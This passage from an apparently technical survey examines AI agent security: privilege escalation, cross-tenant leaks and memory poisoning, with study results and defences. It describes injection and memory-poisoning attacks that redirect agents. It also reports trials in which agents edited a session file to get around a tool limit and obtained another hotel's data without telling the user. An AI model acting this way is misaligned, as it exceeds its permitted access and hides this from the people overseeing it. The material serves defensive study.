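A company can also write narrower rules. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service without including a secret. Cutting off the network prevented all harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger test. When a separate program delivered approved requests, the uploads worked again, but secrets also got through. A filter for known sensitive lines preserved all the harmless work, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret in a slightly different form.

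In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa specified exactly what the report could contain. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports over their formatting. When the software standardised the formatting first, both reports went through and both attacks still failed. The follow-up had only four runs, so it shows that a precise rule can work but not how often it will. For the courier, the equivalent would be a message with fixed fields for a name, a delivery address and a parcel number.

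SecureClaw gives the agent a short summary of each sensitive document and a reference number, so the agent can plan without seeing the full text. A trusted program inserts the full document only when it carries out an approved request. On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%. The summaries reveal some private information by design, so someone still has to decide what they may contain.

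An agent can also continue its task after a refusal. In *AgentLTL* (2026), software blocked calls that broke a rule and told the agent why. When a call was blocked for breaking a rule on the order or number of calls, agents repeated it less than 1.1% of the time. The warnings led to about six more tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma-4.

The manager's request to deal with the morning's tickets is also too vague for a design that plans before reading, because the right steps depend on what the tickets say. The company could write fixed plans for common requests, such as invoice corrections and lost parcels, have the quarantined model choose among them, and send everything else to the manager. An attacker could still influence the choice of plan, but couldn't add steps to it. How much work this leaves the manager would depend mainly on how many tickets fit none of the plans. The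 company can estimate that number from last month's tickets before deployment.

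## Privilege escalation and cross-tenant access

The support agent has to read one customer's prices before it can email them to another customer. The number of records an injected instruction can reach depends on what the agent's credential allows and on whether the software behind each tool checks that credential properly. Data-flow rules don't reduce that number because they act later, when a message goes out.

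### Three boundaries

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody meant to give you. A contact at the haulage firm is allowed to open tickets and read the firm's invoices, but could exceed those permissions through the support agent in three ways. If a ticket gets the agent to issue a credit note, which only the account manager may approve, the contact has gained the permissions of a higher role. If the agent reveals a confidential complaint from the firm's finance director, the contact has reached another user's data within the same organisation. If the agent's reply contains a competitor's prices, the contact has crossed the boundary between tenants.

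A system can protect one of these boundaries and fail at another, so each needs its own test. A vendor that reports "no unauthorised access" should say which boundary it tested.

Some data leaks cross no permission or tenant boundary. An August article in The Hacker News (2026) describes flaws in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. In one demonstration, a single click by a signed-in user sent a private access key out of the company's documents. Rovo follows the permissions set in Atlassian's products, so the attacker could get only what the victim could already open, and a permissions test would have missed this serious leak. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July, and the person who reported it received $6,000.

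### Checking the function and the record

Function-level authorisation controls whether a caller may use an operation, such as issuing a credit note, and object-level authorisation controls which records the caller may use it on. The haulage firm's contact may look up invoices, but the server still has to check that the requested invoice belongs to the firm.

Baig and colleagues put a function-level check in front of their database. If an account with a low role calls a sensitive tool, the server rejects the call before building a query. They describe the check as coarse because it separates sensitive tools from ordinary ones but doesn't distinguish between rows or columns.

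A missing object-level check is easy to overlook because the request looks normal and the caller has a valid login. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found one in their own product, MemClaw, which stores notes for groups of agents. Its rules let agents at trust level 2, but not level 1, read another group's notes. But when a level 1 agent asked for another group's note by its ID, the service returned it. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled the request compared only the tenant.

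The developers fixed this the next day. In a larger test afterwards, level 1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read across groups, and level 2 agents succeeded in all 36 of theirs. The service now returns "not found" for a forbidden request, so the caller can't tell that the note exists.

Until the fix, any agent that knew a note's ID could access the note. Relying on agents not to know an ID is weak protection when they copy IDs into emails, logs and messages to each other.

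For the support agent, the tester needs two ordinary accounts at the haulage firm, one at a competitor, and the manager's account, plus the ID of a record belonging to each account. The tester then tries every tool with every combination of account and ID, and compares the results with a list of what should work. The tester should send these calls straight to the tool server, because the model might refuse to make them, which would hide a missing access check.

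The list must include requests that should succeed, because a server that returned nothing to anyone would pass a test of only forbidden requests. Baig and colleagues included such controls when they tested their deployed system. They also admit that an earlier version of one of their checks could not fail because it recorded a verdict written in advance.

### Inherited credentials and the Google case

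Agents seldom have permissions designed for their task. The support agent inherits the manager's permissions, and other agents inherit a default account from the platform they run on. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a compromised agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could use its broad default permissions to gain privileged access. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), lists tools with excessive permissions as a way for insiders to reach confidential company data.

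Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) describes a more complete escalation, using a flaw the security company found in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers could add their own Python code to a chatbot's workflow. Google ran this code in one shared environment for all chatbots in the same customer project, and code from one chatbot could alter the program that ran the others' code.

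Anyone who could edit one chatbot's workflow could therefore take over every chatbot in the project that used this feature. Varonis showed that an attacker could read users' conversations and make the chatbots ask for passwords. The attacker could then restore the original workflow. The customer couldn't inspect the shared environment, and the customer's logs didn't record the change to it.

The Google flaw let an attacker with limited permissions gain broad ones, but Varonis didn't demonstrate access to other customers' projects. The attacker also needed an edit permission, so a stranger chatting with the bot couldn't have started the attack. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the attack didn't involve the model. A red team that only sent hostile messages to the chatbot would have missed the flaw.

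Varonis also found that code in the shared environment could obtain access tokens for a Google-managed account. The account had few privileges, so the immediate harm was small. But if Google had later given the account more access, any code that could obtain a token would have gained that access too. Inherited credentials generally carry this risk, because whoever widens an account's permissions may not know which agents use it.

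Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and completed the fix in June. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it knew of no customer compromise, and Varonis found no evidence of one. That is somewhat reassuring, but the gap in the logs would have made an attack hard to find.

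### Claims passed between agents

An agent may also gain authority by claiming to have it. Suppose the software company adds a billing agent that can issue credit notes. The support agent passes on a request from a ticket and states that the manager has approved it. If the billing agent accepts this claim, anyone who can influence the support agent can get a credit note. Microsoft calls this failure inter-agent trust escalation.

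Longer chains of agents make it harder to trace a claim to its source. Gaire and colleagues explain that one agent can appear to another as an MCP server, and that agents can delegate tasks to each other as they run. By the time a request reaches the billing agent, "the customer says the manager approved it" may have become "approved by manager".

The receiving software therefore needs evidence an agent can't fabricate. In Baig and colleagues' system, the server takes a caller's permissions only from a token signed by the identity provider and removes any identity claim the caller adds. They tried seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials, including a valid token with extra permissions added, and the server refused all seven. They didn't test whether the server would accept a valid token.

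A system that verifies a caller's identity must also check whether the request is authorized. MemClaw also replaced callers' claims about who they were with the identity linked to their key, but it still returned the forbidden note. Similarly, a token that proves a request came from the support agent doesn't prove that the manager approved this credit note. The approval should name the customer, the action and the amount in a form that the billing software can verify.

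The billing agent should also use only permissions that both it and the original requester hold. Otherwise, the company has moved the confused deputy problem from the support agent to a more powerful one.

### Why checking the tenant isn't enough

In a common design for shared software, each request specifies a tenant. The server checks that the caller may access that tenant, then returns the tenant's records. This is safe enough when the caller is an ordinary program, because the program's code determines which tenant it specifies. An attacker would have to change the code or steal the login.

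This assumption fails with an agent, because the model fills in the tenant's name along with the other values. A hostile ticket from the haulage firm might lead the agent to request a competitor's record. The request would pass the server's access check, because the competitor is among the 12 customers the manager's account is permitted to see, and the server would return the record.

This is the weakness of the stochastic deputy, which has more authority than a request needs, no guarantee of using the right part of it, and one channel for instructions and data. Baig and colleagues express the possible damage as a formula:

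Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

Here p is the account the agent uses, E(p) is the set of tenants that account may access, Rows(t) is the set of all records belonging to tenant t, and ⋃ combines these sets across tenants. If each of the manager's 12 customers has 5,000 records, one successful injection can reach 60,000 records, although the ticket concerns only 5,000. Checking each request against the manager's entitlement doesn't reduce that total, because the manager is allowed to access all 12 customers' records.

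Their solution is to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments. An invoice tool might accept a date range and a payment status but no customer number. The server identifies the customer from the session's credential. The agent then cannot use that tool to request another customer's invoices, even if text in a ticket leads it to try.

### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested this with agents doing hotel administration. The agent's account could access three hotels, and the agent was working on one. They compared a tool that took a hotel number and checked it properly, a tool with no hotel argument, and the original tool with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

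The 373 trials covered eight model configurations: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three GPT-5.6 models and two small open models. Some agents reached the tools through MCP and others through a command line. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log because an agent's summary might leave out a forbidden lookup.

In one set of trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures to make a comparison. With the hotel argument in place, agents tried to retrieve those figures in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied them every time. Claude tried in all 18 of its trials, while the GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 of theirs. Several agents noted that the request might not be authorised but supplied the figures anyway.

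It is debatable whether this was a failure, because the account could access all three hotels and a real manager might well want to compare them. Baig and colleagues deliberately chose an ordinary request because neither a model nor a filter can tell from the wording whether the person has permission. The result shows that validation accepts any hotel on the account's list, but not that an outsider could have caused the request.

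The tests with planted instructions are more relevant to a hostile ticket. One kind of instruction was in the user's message and imitated a system directive, and the other was in a guest's note that the tool returned. Across both kinds, the tool that took a hotel argument leaked data in 46 of 132 trials.

Only the guest's note resembles what a customer could do by opening a ticket. It succeeded in 9 of 66 trials. All nine were with Gemini, which leaked data in half of its 18 trials. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the false directive in all 18 trials but never obeyed the guest's note. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models resisted both kinds of injection every time. A company may change its risk considerably by switching models, even if its own code stays the same. A good result on one kind of injection is also weak evidence that a model will resist another.

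The same planted instructions caused no leaks in 108 trials with the other two setups. The standing instruction also prevented leaks in all 33 trials with the comparison request. Baig and colleagues calculate that, for these 33 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%.

That figure somewhat overstates the instruction's effect, because 15 of the 33 trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the request even without it. The Claude results are better evidence, with leaks in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of 18 with it. The effect is large, but by the same method, zero leaks in 18 trials is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 18%. The researchers didn't test the instruction on Gemini, which had been the most likely to leak.

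### How 12 agents got around the tool

With the hotel argument removed, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent still obtained the other hotel's data. The test software kept the current hotel's identity in an ordinary file, and agents with access to a command shell could change it or supply a different one. Gemini did this in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 1 of 13. The agent did not tell the user in any of these 12 trials.

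The researchers' first detector found only five of these 12 cases because it looked for calls that used an unfamiliar file, and the other seven agents had edited the file they already had. The researchers found all 12 by checking which hotel was active at each call.

Baig and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the test set-up, since their real system keeps the same information in a signed token that an agent can't forge. Altered tokens were refused, which supports that claim. But the difference between the test set-up and the real system means the trials tested only the removal of the argument, and no agent was tested against the full design.

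The researchers at first suspected that shell access explained the escapes. To check, they ran Claude through MCP with the argument removed, 15 times with a shell and 15 times without, and it never escaped. An agent that can edit a file won't necessarily do so. The comparison covers only one model family, so a company would be unwise to assume that other models would behave the same way.

Some agents also used a session file that belonged to a neighbouring trial, and the server's log attributed their actions to the file's owner. One Claude trial appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction when another agent had used its session. The researchers removed such records by comparing timestamps. The same confusion could occur at a company whose agents share credentials, since most logs record the credential and can't show which agent used it.

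Another limit matters more for the support agent. In the trials, the session without a hotel argument covered one hotel, but in the full design a session covers everything the account may access. If a tool needs a single tenant, the agent first picks one from the permitted list, and the server checks the choice. In the account manager's case, the model would again choose the customer and could again access 60,000 records. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their log can't distinguish a correct query from one about the wrong permitted tenant.

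To get down to 5,000 records, ordinary software has to choose the customer before the agent reads anything. When a ticket arrives from a verified contact at the haulage firm, the ticket system could issue a short-lived credential for that firm alone. The text of the ticket must not influence this choice, or an attacker could name a different customer in it.

### Shared memory and the 43.9% leak rate

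Limiting an agent's credential to one customer doesn't help much if the agent can read notes about all 12 customers in a shared memory. Margalit and colleagues studied this risk in MemClaw, with four groups of six agents inside one tenant. One agent in each group stored one note for its group and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then looked for all eight notes, for a total of 192 attempts. According to the labels on the notes, 164 of these attempts should have failed.

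When the test requested the notes by ID, the service returned them in all 164 cases. The design allowed this because the test used a key that could read everything in the tenant. The failure described earlier, in which a level 1 agent read another group's note, came from a separate test with more restricted keys.

The results for semantic search, which finds notes by similarity of meaning, are harder to excuse because each search named the agent's group as a filter. The service still returned the forbidden note in 72 of the 164 cases (43.9%), and it failed to return 4 of the 28 notes it should have found. In 20 of the 164 cases, the agent was looking for a colleague's private note within its own group. Even if all 20 leaked, the other 52 leaks crossed from one group to another.

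The searches also used the tenant-wide key, so the 43.9% measures how often the group filter failed. It doesn't show that an agent with a restricted key would have obtained those notes. In another test of the same service, agents made 80 searches for facts that belonged to other groups, and none succeeded. Margalit and colleagues don't explain why the two results differ so much. They also don't report measuring the search filter again after they fixed access by ID.

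The study provides no direct evidence about leaks between organisations because all the agents belonged to one tenant. The authors expect the service to reject requests from other tenants, but they didn't test this. They were also testing their own product, and they say an independent replication would carry more weight.

The support agent's owner should still be wary of keeping notes about all 12 customers in one store, with the customer's name as a search filter. A separate store for each customer, opened with a key for that customer only, would leave a faulty filter with nothing to leak. (An attacker who plants a false note is a different problem, because the reader may have every right to see it.)

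### Leaks between organisations

Data can leak between tenants without an attacker. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, warned customers that a bug in its new MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to users in another. A user could have received that data through an ordinary request, without stealing a password or deceiving a model. Asana took the server offline while it fixed the bug.

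To find such a bug, a tester can put dummy values in two tenants' records, have users in both make normal requests at the same time, and search every response for the other tenant's values. This works better than attack prompts. The requests are simultaneous because some faults appear only when users share resources. For example, Baig and colleagues warn that software often reuses database connections to save time. If a connection still carries the previous caller's permissions, the next caller can read that tenant's data, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

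A more recent case combined shared infrastructure with a manipulated agent. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published a report on data leaking between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in containers that are supposed to be isolated from one another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers from different accounts could reach the same internal service, so one account could read what another had written to it. An attacker could use this to pass instructions to a victim's agent and receive private data back.

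The route had already closed when Check Point finished its report. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the internal service involved. The case is good evidence that such a channel existed, but not that anyone used it against real customers. A tenant test also has to include supporting services, because a tester who checked only whether one user could open another's conversations would have missed this channel.

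A claim about Rovo from the same month has much weaker evidence. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) says that users could run code in sessions belonging to other organisations. The page is a machine-written summary of a Reddit post, and the claim remains unconfirmed. This is separate from the Rovo flaws that Atlassian fixed in July, which exposed only data that the victim could already open.

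### Prompt, tool, credential or database

There are four places where the owner of the support agent can limit it to one customer. The table draws on tests by Baig and colleagues, which covered all four, but not equally well.

| Where the limit is | How it works | Test result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction tells the model to stay with one customer | No leaks in 33 trials with the comparison request | A different model, or a more persuasive request |
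| Tool | No argument names a customer | No forbidden call accepted in 56 trials, but 12 agents went around the tool | A shell, or any other route to the data |
| Credential | A signed token lists the permitted customers | All seven kinds of bad credential refused | A valid token that lists too many customers |
| Database | Queries can return only permitted rows | Unfiltered reads refused on a local copy | Wrong labels on rows, or a reused connection |

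The prompt is the easiest limit to add and can reduce mistakes, but it depends on the model following it. The other limits rely on one another. Removing the customer number from a tool's arguments does little if the agent can rewrite its own session, as does signing a token if a new tool doesn't filter its query.

Software can misread a token even when the token is signed. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their software accepted digits from other scripts as ordinary numbers, so several group names that looked different to an administrator could all have given access to the same tenant. The researchers changed the software to accept only the digits 0 to 9.

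The database can protect against forgotten filters. Baig and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the stronger one, the agent's account can't read the underlying tables, so a query without a filter produces an error. In the weaker one, a single program module adds the filter to every query, but a developer who connects to the database without using that module can read every tenant's data. Their production system uses the weaker arrangement because the stronger one requires changes to the main database that they had not yet been authorised to make.

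Filters also have to cover every table in a query. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected link between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's records. A query that filtered only the bookings would have looked correctly restricted but revealed names and phone numbers of guests from other hotels.

Strict filtering can hide data that the agent needs. In one large table, more than three-quarters of the rows had no tenant label, so the filters hid them from everyone. This is safer than showing them to everyone, but a support agent using such a table might tell the haulage firm that it has no unpaid invoices when its unpaid invoices just lack a label.

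Isolation also added more delay than the researchers had first assumed. Opening a new database connection for every request, which avoids the reuse problem, added about 0.6 seconds over their network. With the weaker arrangement, a typical query took about 1.1 seconds for an account with 10 hotels but 10 seconds for one with 15. The stronger arrangement took 1.5 seconds for an account with 20. An account manager with 12 customers would be in the range where the slowdown began, though that threshold results from a missing index in this database and would differ elsewhere.

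A credential limited to one customer would prevent the agent from answering some reasonable questions, such as which of the manager's 12 customers have overdue invoices. The company could handle these in a separate session that covers all 12 but can't open tickets, attachments or any field that customers can edit. The manager would have to switch sessions between answering a ticket and comparing accounts, but a hostile ticket could reach only the records of the customer that sent it.

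## Memory poisoning and persistence across sessions

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. Suppose a ticket on Tuesday falsely says that a haulage firm has a new billing address, and the support agent saves this as a fact. On Friday, the account manager asks the agent to send the firm its latest invoice. The agent reads the note and emails the invoice to a stranger. Limiting the agent's credential to that one customer wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read the note.

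### From the first note to a later session

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that agents write to memory. Text in the context window can directly tell the agent to remember something. A standing rule in the system prompt can tell the agent to save whatever it judges useful. The software can have the model summarise the conversation into memory when the context window fills up or the session ends. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

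An attacker's text can get into memory by any of these routes, because the model draws on the whole context window, including tickets. Only the first route requires text that looks like a command. The claim about the billing address contains no command, and a rule to save useful facts about customers would seem to cover it.

Some memory systems keep the full text of a session, while others keep a summary, a list of extracted facts or a graph of how people and things are related. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added attacker text to a single tool result and checked whether five memory systems stored it. Four stored some version of it in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, stored it in only 61%.

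Processing can also help the attacker. A model might shorten "the ticket says invoices should go to a new address" to a plain statement of the firm's billing address, leaving no sign in the note that a stranger made the claim.

Most systems retrieve memories by similarity. When Friday's request mentions the haulage firm and an invoice, the software looks for notes on similar subjects and adds the best matches to the context window. Other systems work differently. HERMES, one of two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, automatically copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. The other agent, OpenClaw, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

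A memory system may store an entry but never retrieve it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the system had saved the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only related facts that did not include the text.

The delay makes the cause hard to find. By Friday, Tuesday's ticket is no longer in the context window. The log of Friday's session contains an ordinary request from the manager, a note from the agent's memory and an email to the address in that note. Microsoft points out that memory events usually happen separately from the user's interactions, so the manager may have had no chance to object on Tuesday.

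Memory poisoning differs from data extraction, in which someone gets the agent to reveal what its memory contains. Extraction doesn't change the memory, and restricting who can read it would help. That doesn't help against poisoning, because the manager is supposed to be able to read the agent's notes.

It also differs from poisoning a document collection, such as the manuals an agent searches for answers. Both attacks depend on a later search finding the attacker's text. But a company can compare its manuals with approved copies, whereas the agent writes its own notes and there may be no other copy. (Data that biases an agent within one session is a separate problem too, unless the agent saves it.)

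### What the attacker has to be able to do

AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. Someone with that much access to the support agent could probably do worse than plant a note, so such tests are weak evidence of what an attacker can achieve through a hostile ticket.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped this assumption. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user sends queries that lead the agent to write the harmful records itself. In one test, a medical agent answered questions about one patient with another patient's data. The other tests covered online shopping and multiple-choice questions. The attack requires users to share one memory, so that one person's queries can affect another's answers. To use MINJA against the support agent, an attacker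 would need the manager's account.

In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker instead supplies a document, such as a software project's README file, and a data-analysis agent runs the code inside it. The code builds a memory store that includes false records of past successes, such as ones in which skipping a validation check worked well. The agent later finds these records when it looks for past successes to imitate. However, running code from an untrusted document is arguably a more urgent problem than the poisoned memory.

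Dash and colleagues assumed an attacker with less access, who can only place text in content the agent reads, such as web pages, emails and files. They ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and HERMES. After each first session, they inspected the memory store, then started a second session with a related request to see whether the planted text affected the agent's behaviour.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) contains the closest match to the support agent. The attacker only sends emails and calendar invitations to someone whose assistant reads every message. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The researchers tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each already holding a simulated work week.

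| Study | Attacker's access | Models | Planted entry stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary use of an agent with shared memory | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 98.2% | 76.8% of test queries |
| Srivastava and He | A document whose code the agent runs | GPT-4o | Not reported | 23 of 48 retrieved records were poisoned |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Text in outside content | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.25% | 17.40% of stored entries |
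| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | Text in outside content | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.67% | 64.70% of stored entries |
| Torres and colleagues | Emails and calendar invitations | GPT-5.4 mini and three others | About 98% | About 60% |

The last column mixes different measures. Dash and colleagues counted later effects only among entries that the agent had stored. Combining the two rates for each kind of attack gives a later effect in about 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of HERMES, which saves information more freely and loads it without a search. These features also make an agent more useful on long projects, so developers have a reason to keep them.

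The MemoryGraft figure measures retrieval and doesn't show that the agent acted on what it retrieved. Still, just 10 poisoned records out of 110 made up almost half of the results. However, the test had only 12 queries, and the researchers wrote both the queries and the legitimate records.

The source of the planted text also seems to matter. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, and poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from user input. This is a concern for the support agent, which receives tickets, attachments and customer records as tool results.

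A tester can't measure this risk just by reusing a standard prompt injection. When Torres and colleagues tried one from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agents stored it about as often as the other planted text, but it affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases. The injection had little in common with later requests, so memory searches seldom returned it.

### When memory already holds legitimate entries

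The MINJA tests started with an empty or nearly empty memory, although Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack to test how existing entries affect it. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate entries already in memory, the rates were 6.67% and zero. They conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison.

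That seems too optimistic. The agent retrieved only three entries for each question, and two of the six legitimate ones were about the targeted patient. When the agent retrieved ten entries, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o mini and 27% on Llama, although the attacker had also sent more queries by then. The test covered only one pair of patients and one question.

Dong and colleagues' results vary a lot by task. When they increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another. It barely changed for the shopping agent.

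The total number of legitimate entries probably matters less than the number that match the later request better than the false entry does. A million notes about other customers would do little to stop the agent from retrieving a false note about the haulage firm's billing address when the manager asks about the firm's invoices.

Attackers can also write entries that are likely to match. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted three records among 300 legitimate ones. The agent then chose a risky tool over a safe one in up to 85.9% of cases. For example, it shut down a server instead of diagnosing the fault. The researchers assumed the attacker could practise on a copy of the memory software, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a company's private system.

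In a more recent test with GPT-5.6 Luna, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 ordinary sessions before the agent encountered the attacker's text. The text still changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 45% of runs with the memory system Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0 and 13% with Graphiti. This didn't happen in any runs with Letta, although it had been one of the most affected systems in earlier tests. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing memories influenced which new information it promoted to the part of memory that is always in context.

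Measured by task, the effect was much smaller, with at most 5.3% of later tasks affected. Most of the support agent's work could proceed normally for weeks after an attack, but one misdirected invoice is enough to cause a leak. Baek and colleagues found that published red-teaming pays less attention to persistent and long-running threats like this than to other attacks on agents.

### Delayed action in Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products

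Researchers have found memory flaws in commercial products too. Dash and colleagues cite reports on Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, wrote the Gemini report. Microsoft also credits him as the first of three people to report the cases behind its own account of memory attacks.

That account of how Microsoft protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot describes a hypothetical attack. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions to leak the user's schedule. The assistant reads the document and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the schedule.

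The instructions must have survived somewhere between the two conversations, but Microsoft doesn't explain where. A tester needs to know, because clearing the list of saved memories might not clear a conversation history or a stored summary. Microsoft says the scenario reflects patterns in real research, but it doesn't link specific details to the three researchers' reports or say when it fixed each flaw.

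Dash and colleagues tested a shorter delay, in which the planted text takes effect only after the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to something. On OpenClaw, this attack added an entry to memory in 68% of cases, the highest rate of the five attack types they tried on that agent, possibly because the user's reply makes the memory write look approved.

Microsoft's red team often combined memory poisoning with injection through outside content. It reports that one successful injection is enough for the agent to carry the instruction from session to session without further action by the attacker.

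Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot now strips suspected injections from content before saving it, and is designed to check whether each explicit memory write fits what the user wanted. That check may not cover several of the routes that Dash and colleagues describe, because they involve no direct command to save anything. Organisations can restrict memory by policy, see in their audit logs when a memory changes, and search for and remove stored data. Some of these features depend on configuration and licensing.

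### Checks before writing

Detectors built for prompt injection can inspect text before an agent saves it, but they work best on text that sounds like a command. PromptArmor, the most accurate of four that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they used the same method with a different model. It caught 85% of the planted text that contained commands, but only 6% of the text that politely stated false facts.

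They also built a check specifically for memory, in which a model scores each possible entry on several questions, including where it came from, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. With three of the four models, the strictest version let through 15% of planted entries on average. With Llama 3.1 8B it let through 77%, so the defence depends heavily on the scoring model.

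The defence reduced ordinary performance only slightly in the simulated work week. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did might get around it.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a similar scoring system and found it too strict with one model and too lenient with another. With GPT-4o mini, it rejected all 23 possible entries, including legitimate ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries and gave each one a perfect trust score, although 54 of them were malicious.

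A model can judge whether a new billing address is plausible, but it needs outside evidence to know whether the address is right. The company could have the agent compare the claim with the verified contact in the customer record. It could also forbid the agent from saving addresses, since the record already holds the current one. Dash and colleagues similarly recommend precise rules about what an agent may store. These rules work less well for information with no official record, such as how a customer likes to be addressed.

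### Origin, isolation and expiry

A record of origin would show that the new address came from an attachment to Tuesday's ticket. Srivastava and He propose a strict version, in which the agent signs the record of each task it has completed and validated, and later ignores any record without a valid signature. They haven't tested it, but it should block records that a stranger's file adds to the store. However, a signature proves only who wrote an entry. In the MINJA attack, the agent wrote the false records itself and might well have signed them.

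The software also has to decide what to do with an entry from an untrusted source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a rule that lowered the ranking of such entries in searches. The penalty was so strong that an untrusted entry ranked below any moderately similar trusted one. None of the entries needed to answer 120 questions survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The support agent would have the same problem, because much of what it needs to remember comes from customers. The paper suggests reserving a limited number of places in the results for untrusted entries instead, but doesn't implement this.

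The company can also extend its checks on tool arguments to memory, so that a note from a ticket never supplies the recipient of an email.

Isolating each user's or customer's memory limits leaks between them and makes MINJA much harder, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over someone's account. Isolation doesn't prevent a contact at the haulage firm from poisoning the notes about that firm.

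Separating memories by type of work might also reduce the damage. In four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, text aimed at one kind of task, such as banking, also affected other kinds, though less often.

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. In four of the five systems, the effect faded over later sessions, but with Letta it stayed at around 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. Dong and colleagues point out that an expiry date doesn't help if the attacker acts shortly before the victim does. Expiry also removes useful old notes, such as the terms a customer agreed to last year.

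### Fresh checks at retrieval

An entry that passed the first check can be checked again when a search returns it. Torres and colleagues had a model remove retrieved entries that contained instructions, contradicted trusted information or made claims it couldn't verify. Combined with their strictest check on new entries, this kept the average attack success rate below 12% for three models and at 20% for Llama.

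A second check adds little protection if it relies on the result of the first. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' retrieval filter would have removed none of the 82 entries that Gemini accepted, because it used the same perfect scores. A better check for the support agent would look up the firm's current billing contact just before sending the invoice. This takes an extra tool call and works only if the customer record is correct.

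### Logs, copies and deletion

An investigator tracing Friday's misdirected invoice has to connect the email to the note, and the note to Tuesday's attachment, so a log that records only that a memory changed isn't enough. Microsoft describes a full trail, from the source content to the memory to its later influence, as a goal for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Deleting the original note may not remove the false address, because agents copy information from old memories into new ones. After the agent uses the false address on Friday, it may save a summary saying it sent the firm's invoice there. That summary looks like independent support for the original note.

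Yang and colleagues measured this copying in A-MEM, using text optimised for the attack. Among the later tasks where a search returned any of the attacker's content, the results contained at least one copy in 63% and only copies in 13%. Deleting only the original entry at that point would have left a working version behind.

Copies also weaken expiry, because each copy gets a new date. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES treats each error-free run of a skill as evidence that its steps are valid, so later revisions may build on a harmful step. HERMES also loads a fixed copy of its memory when a session starts, so an open session could keep using an entry after someone deletes it from the store.

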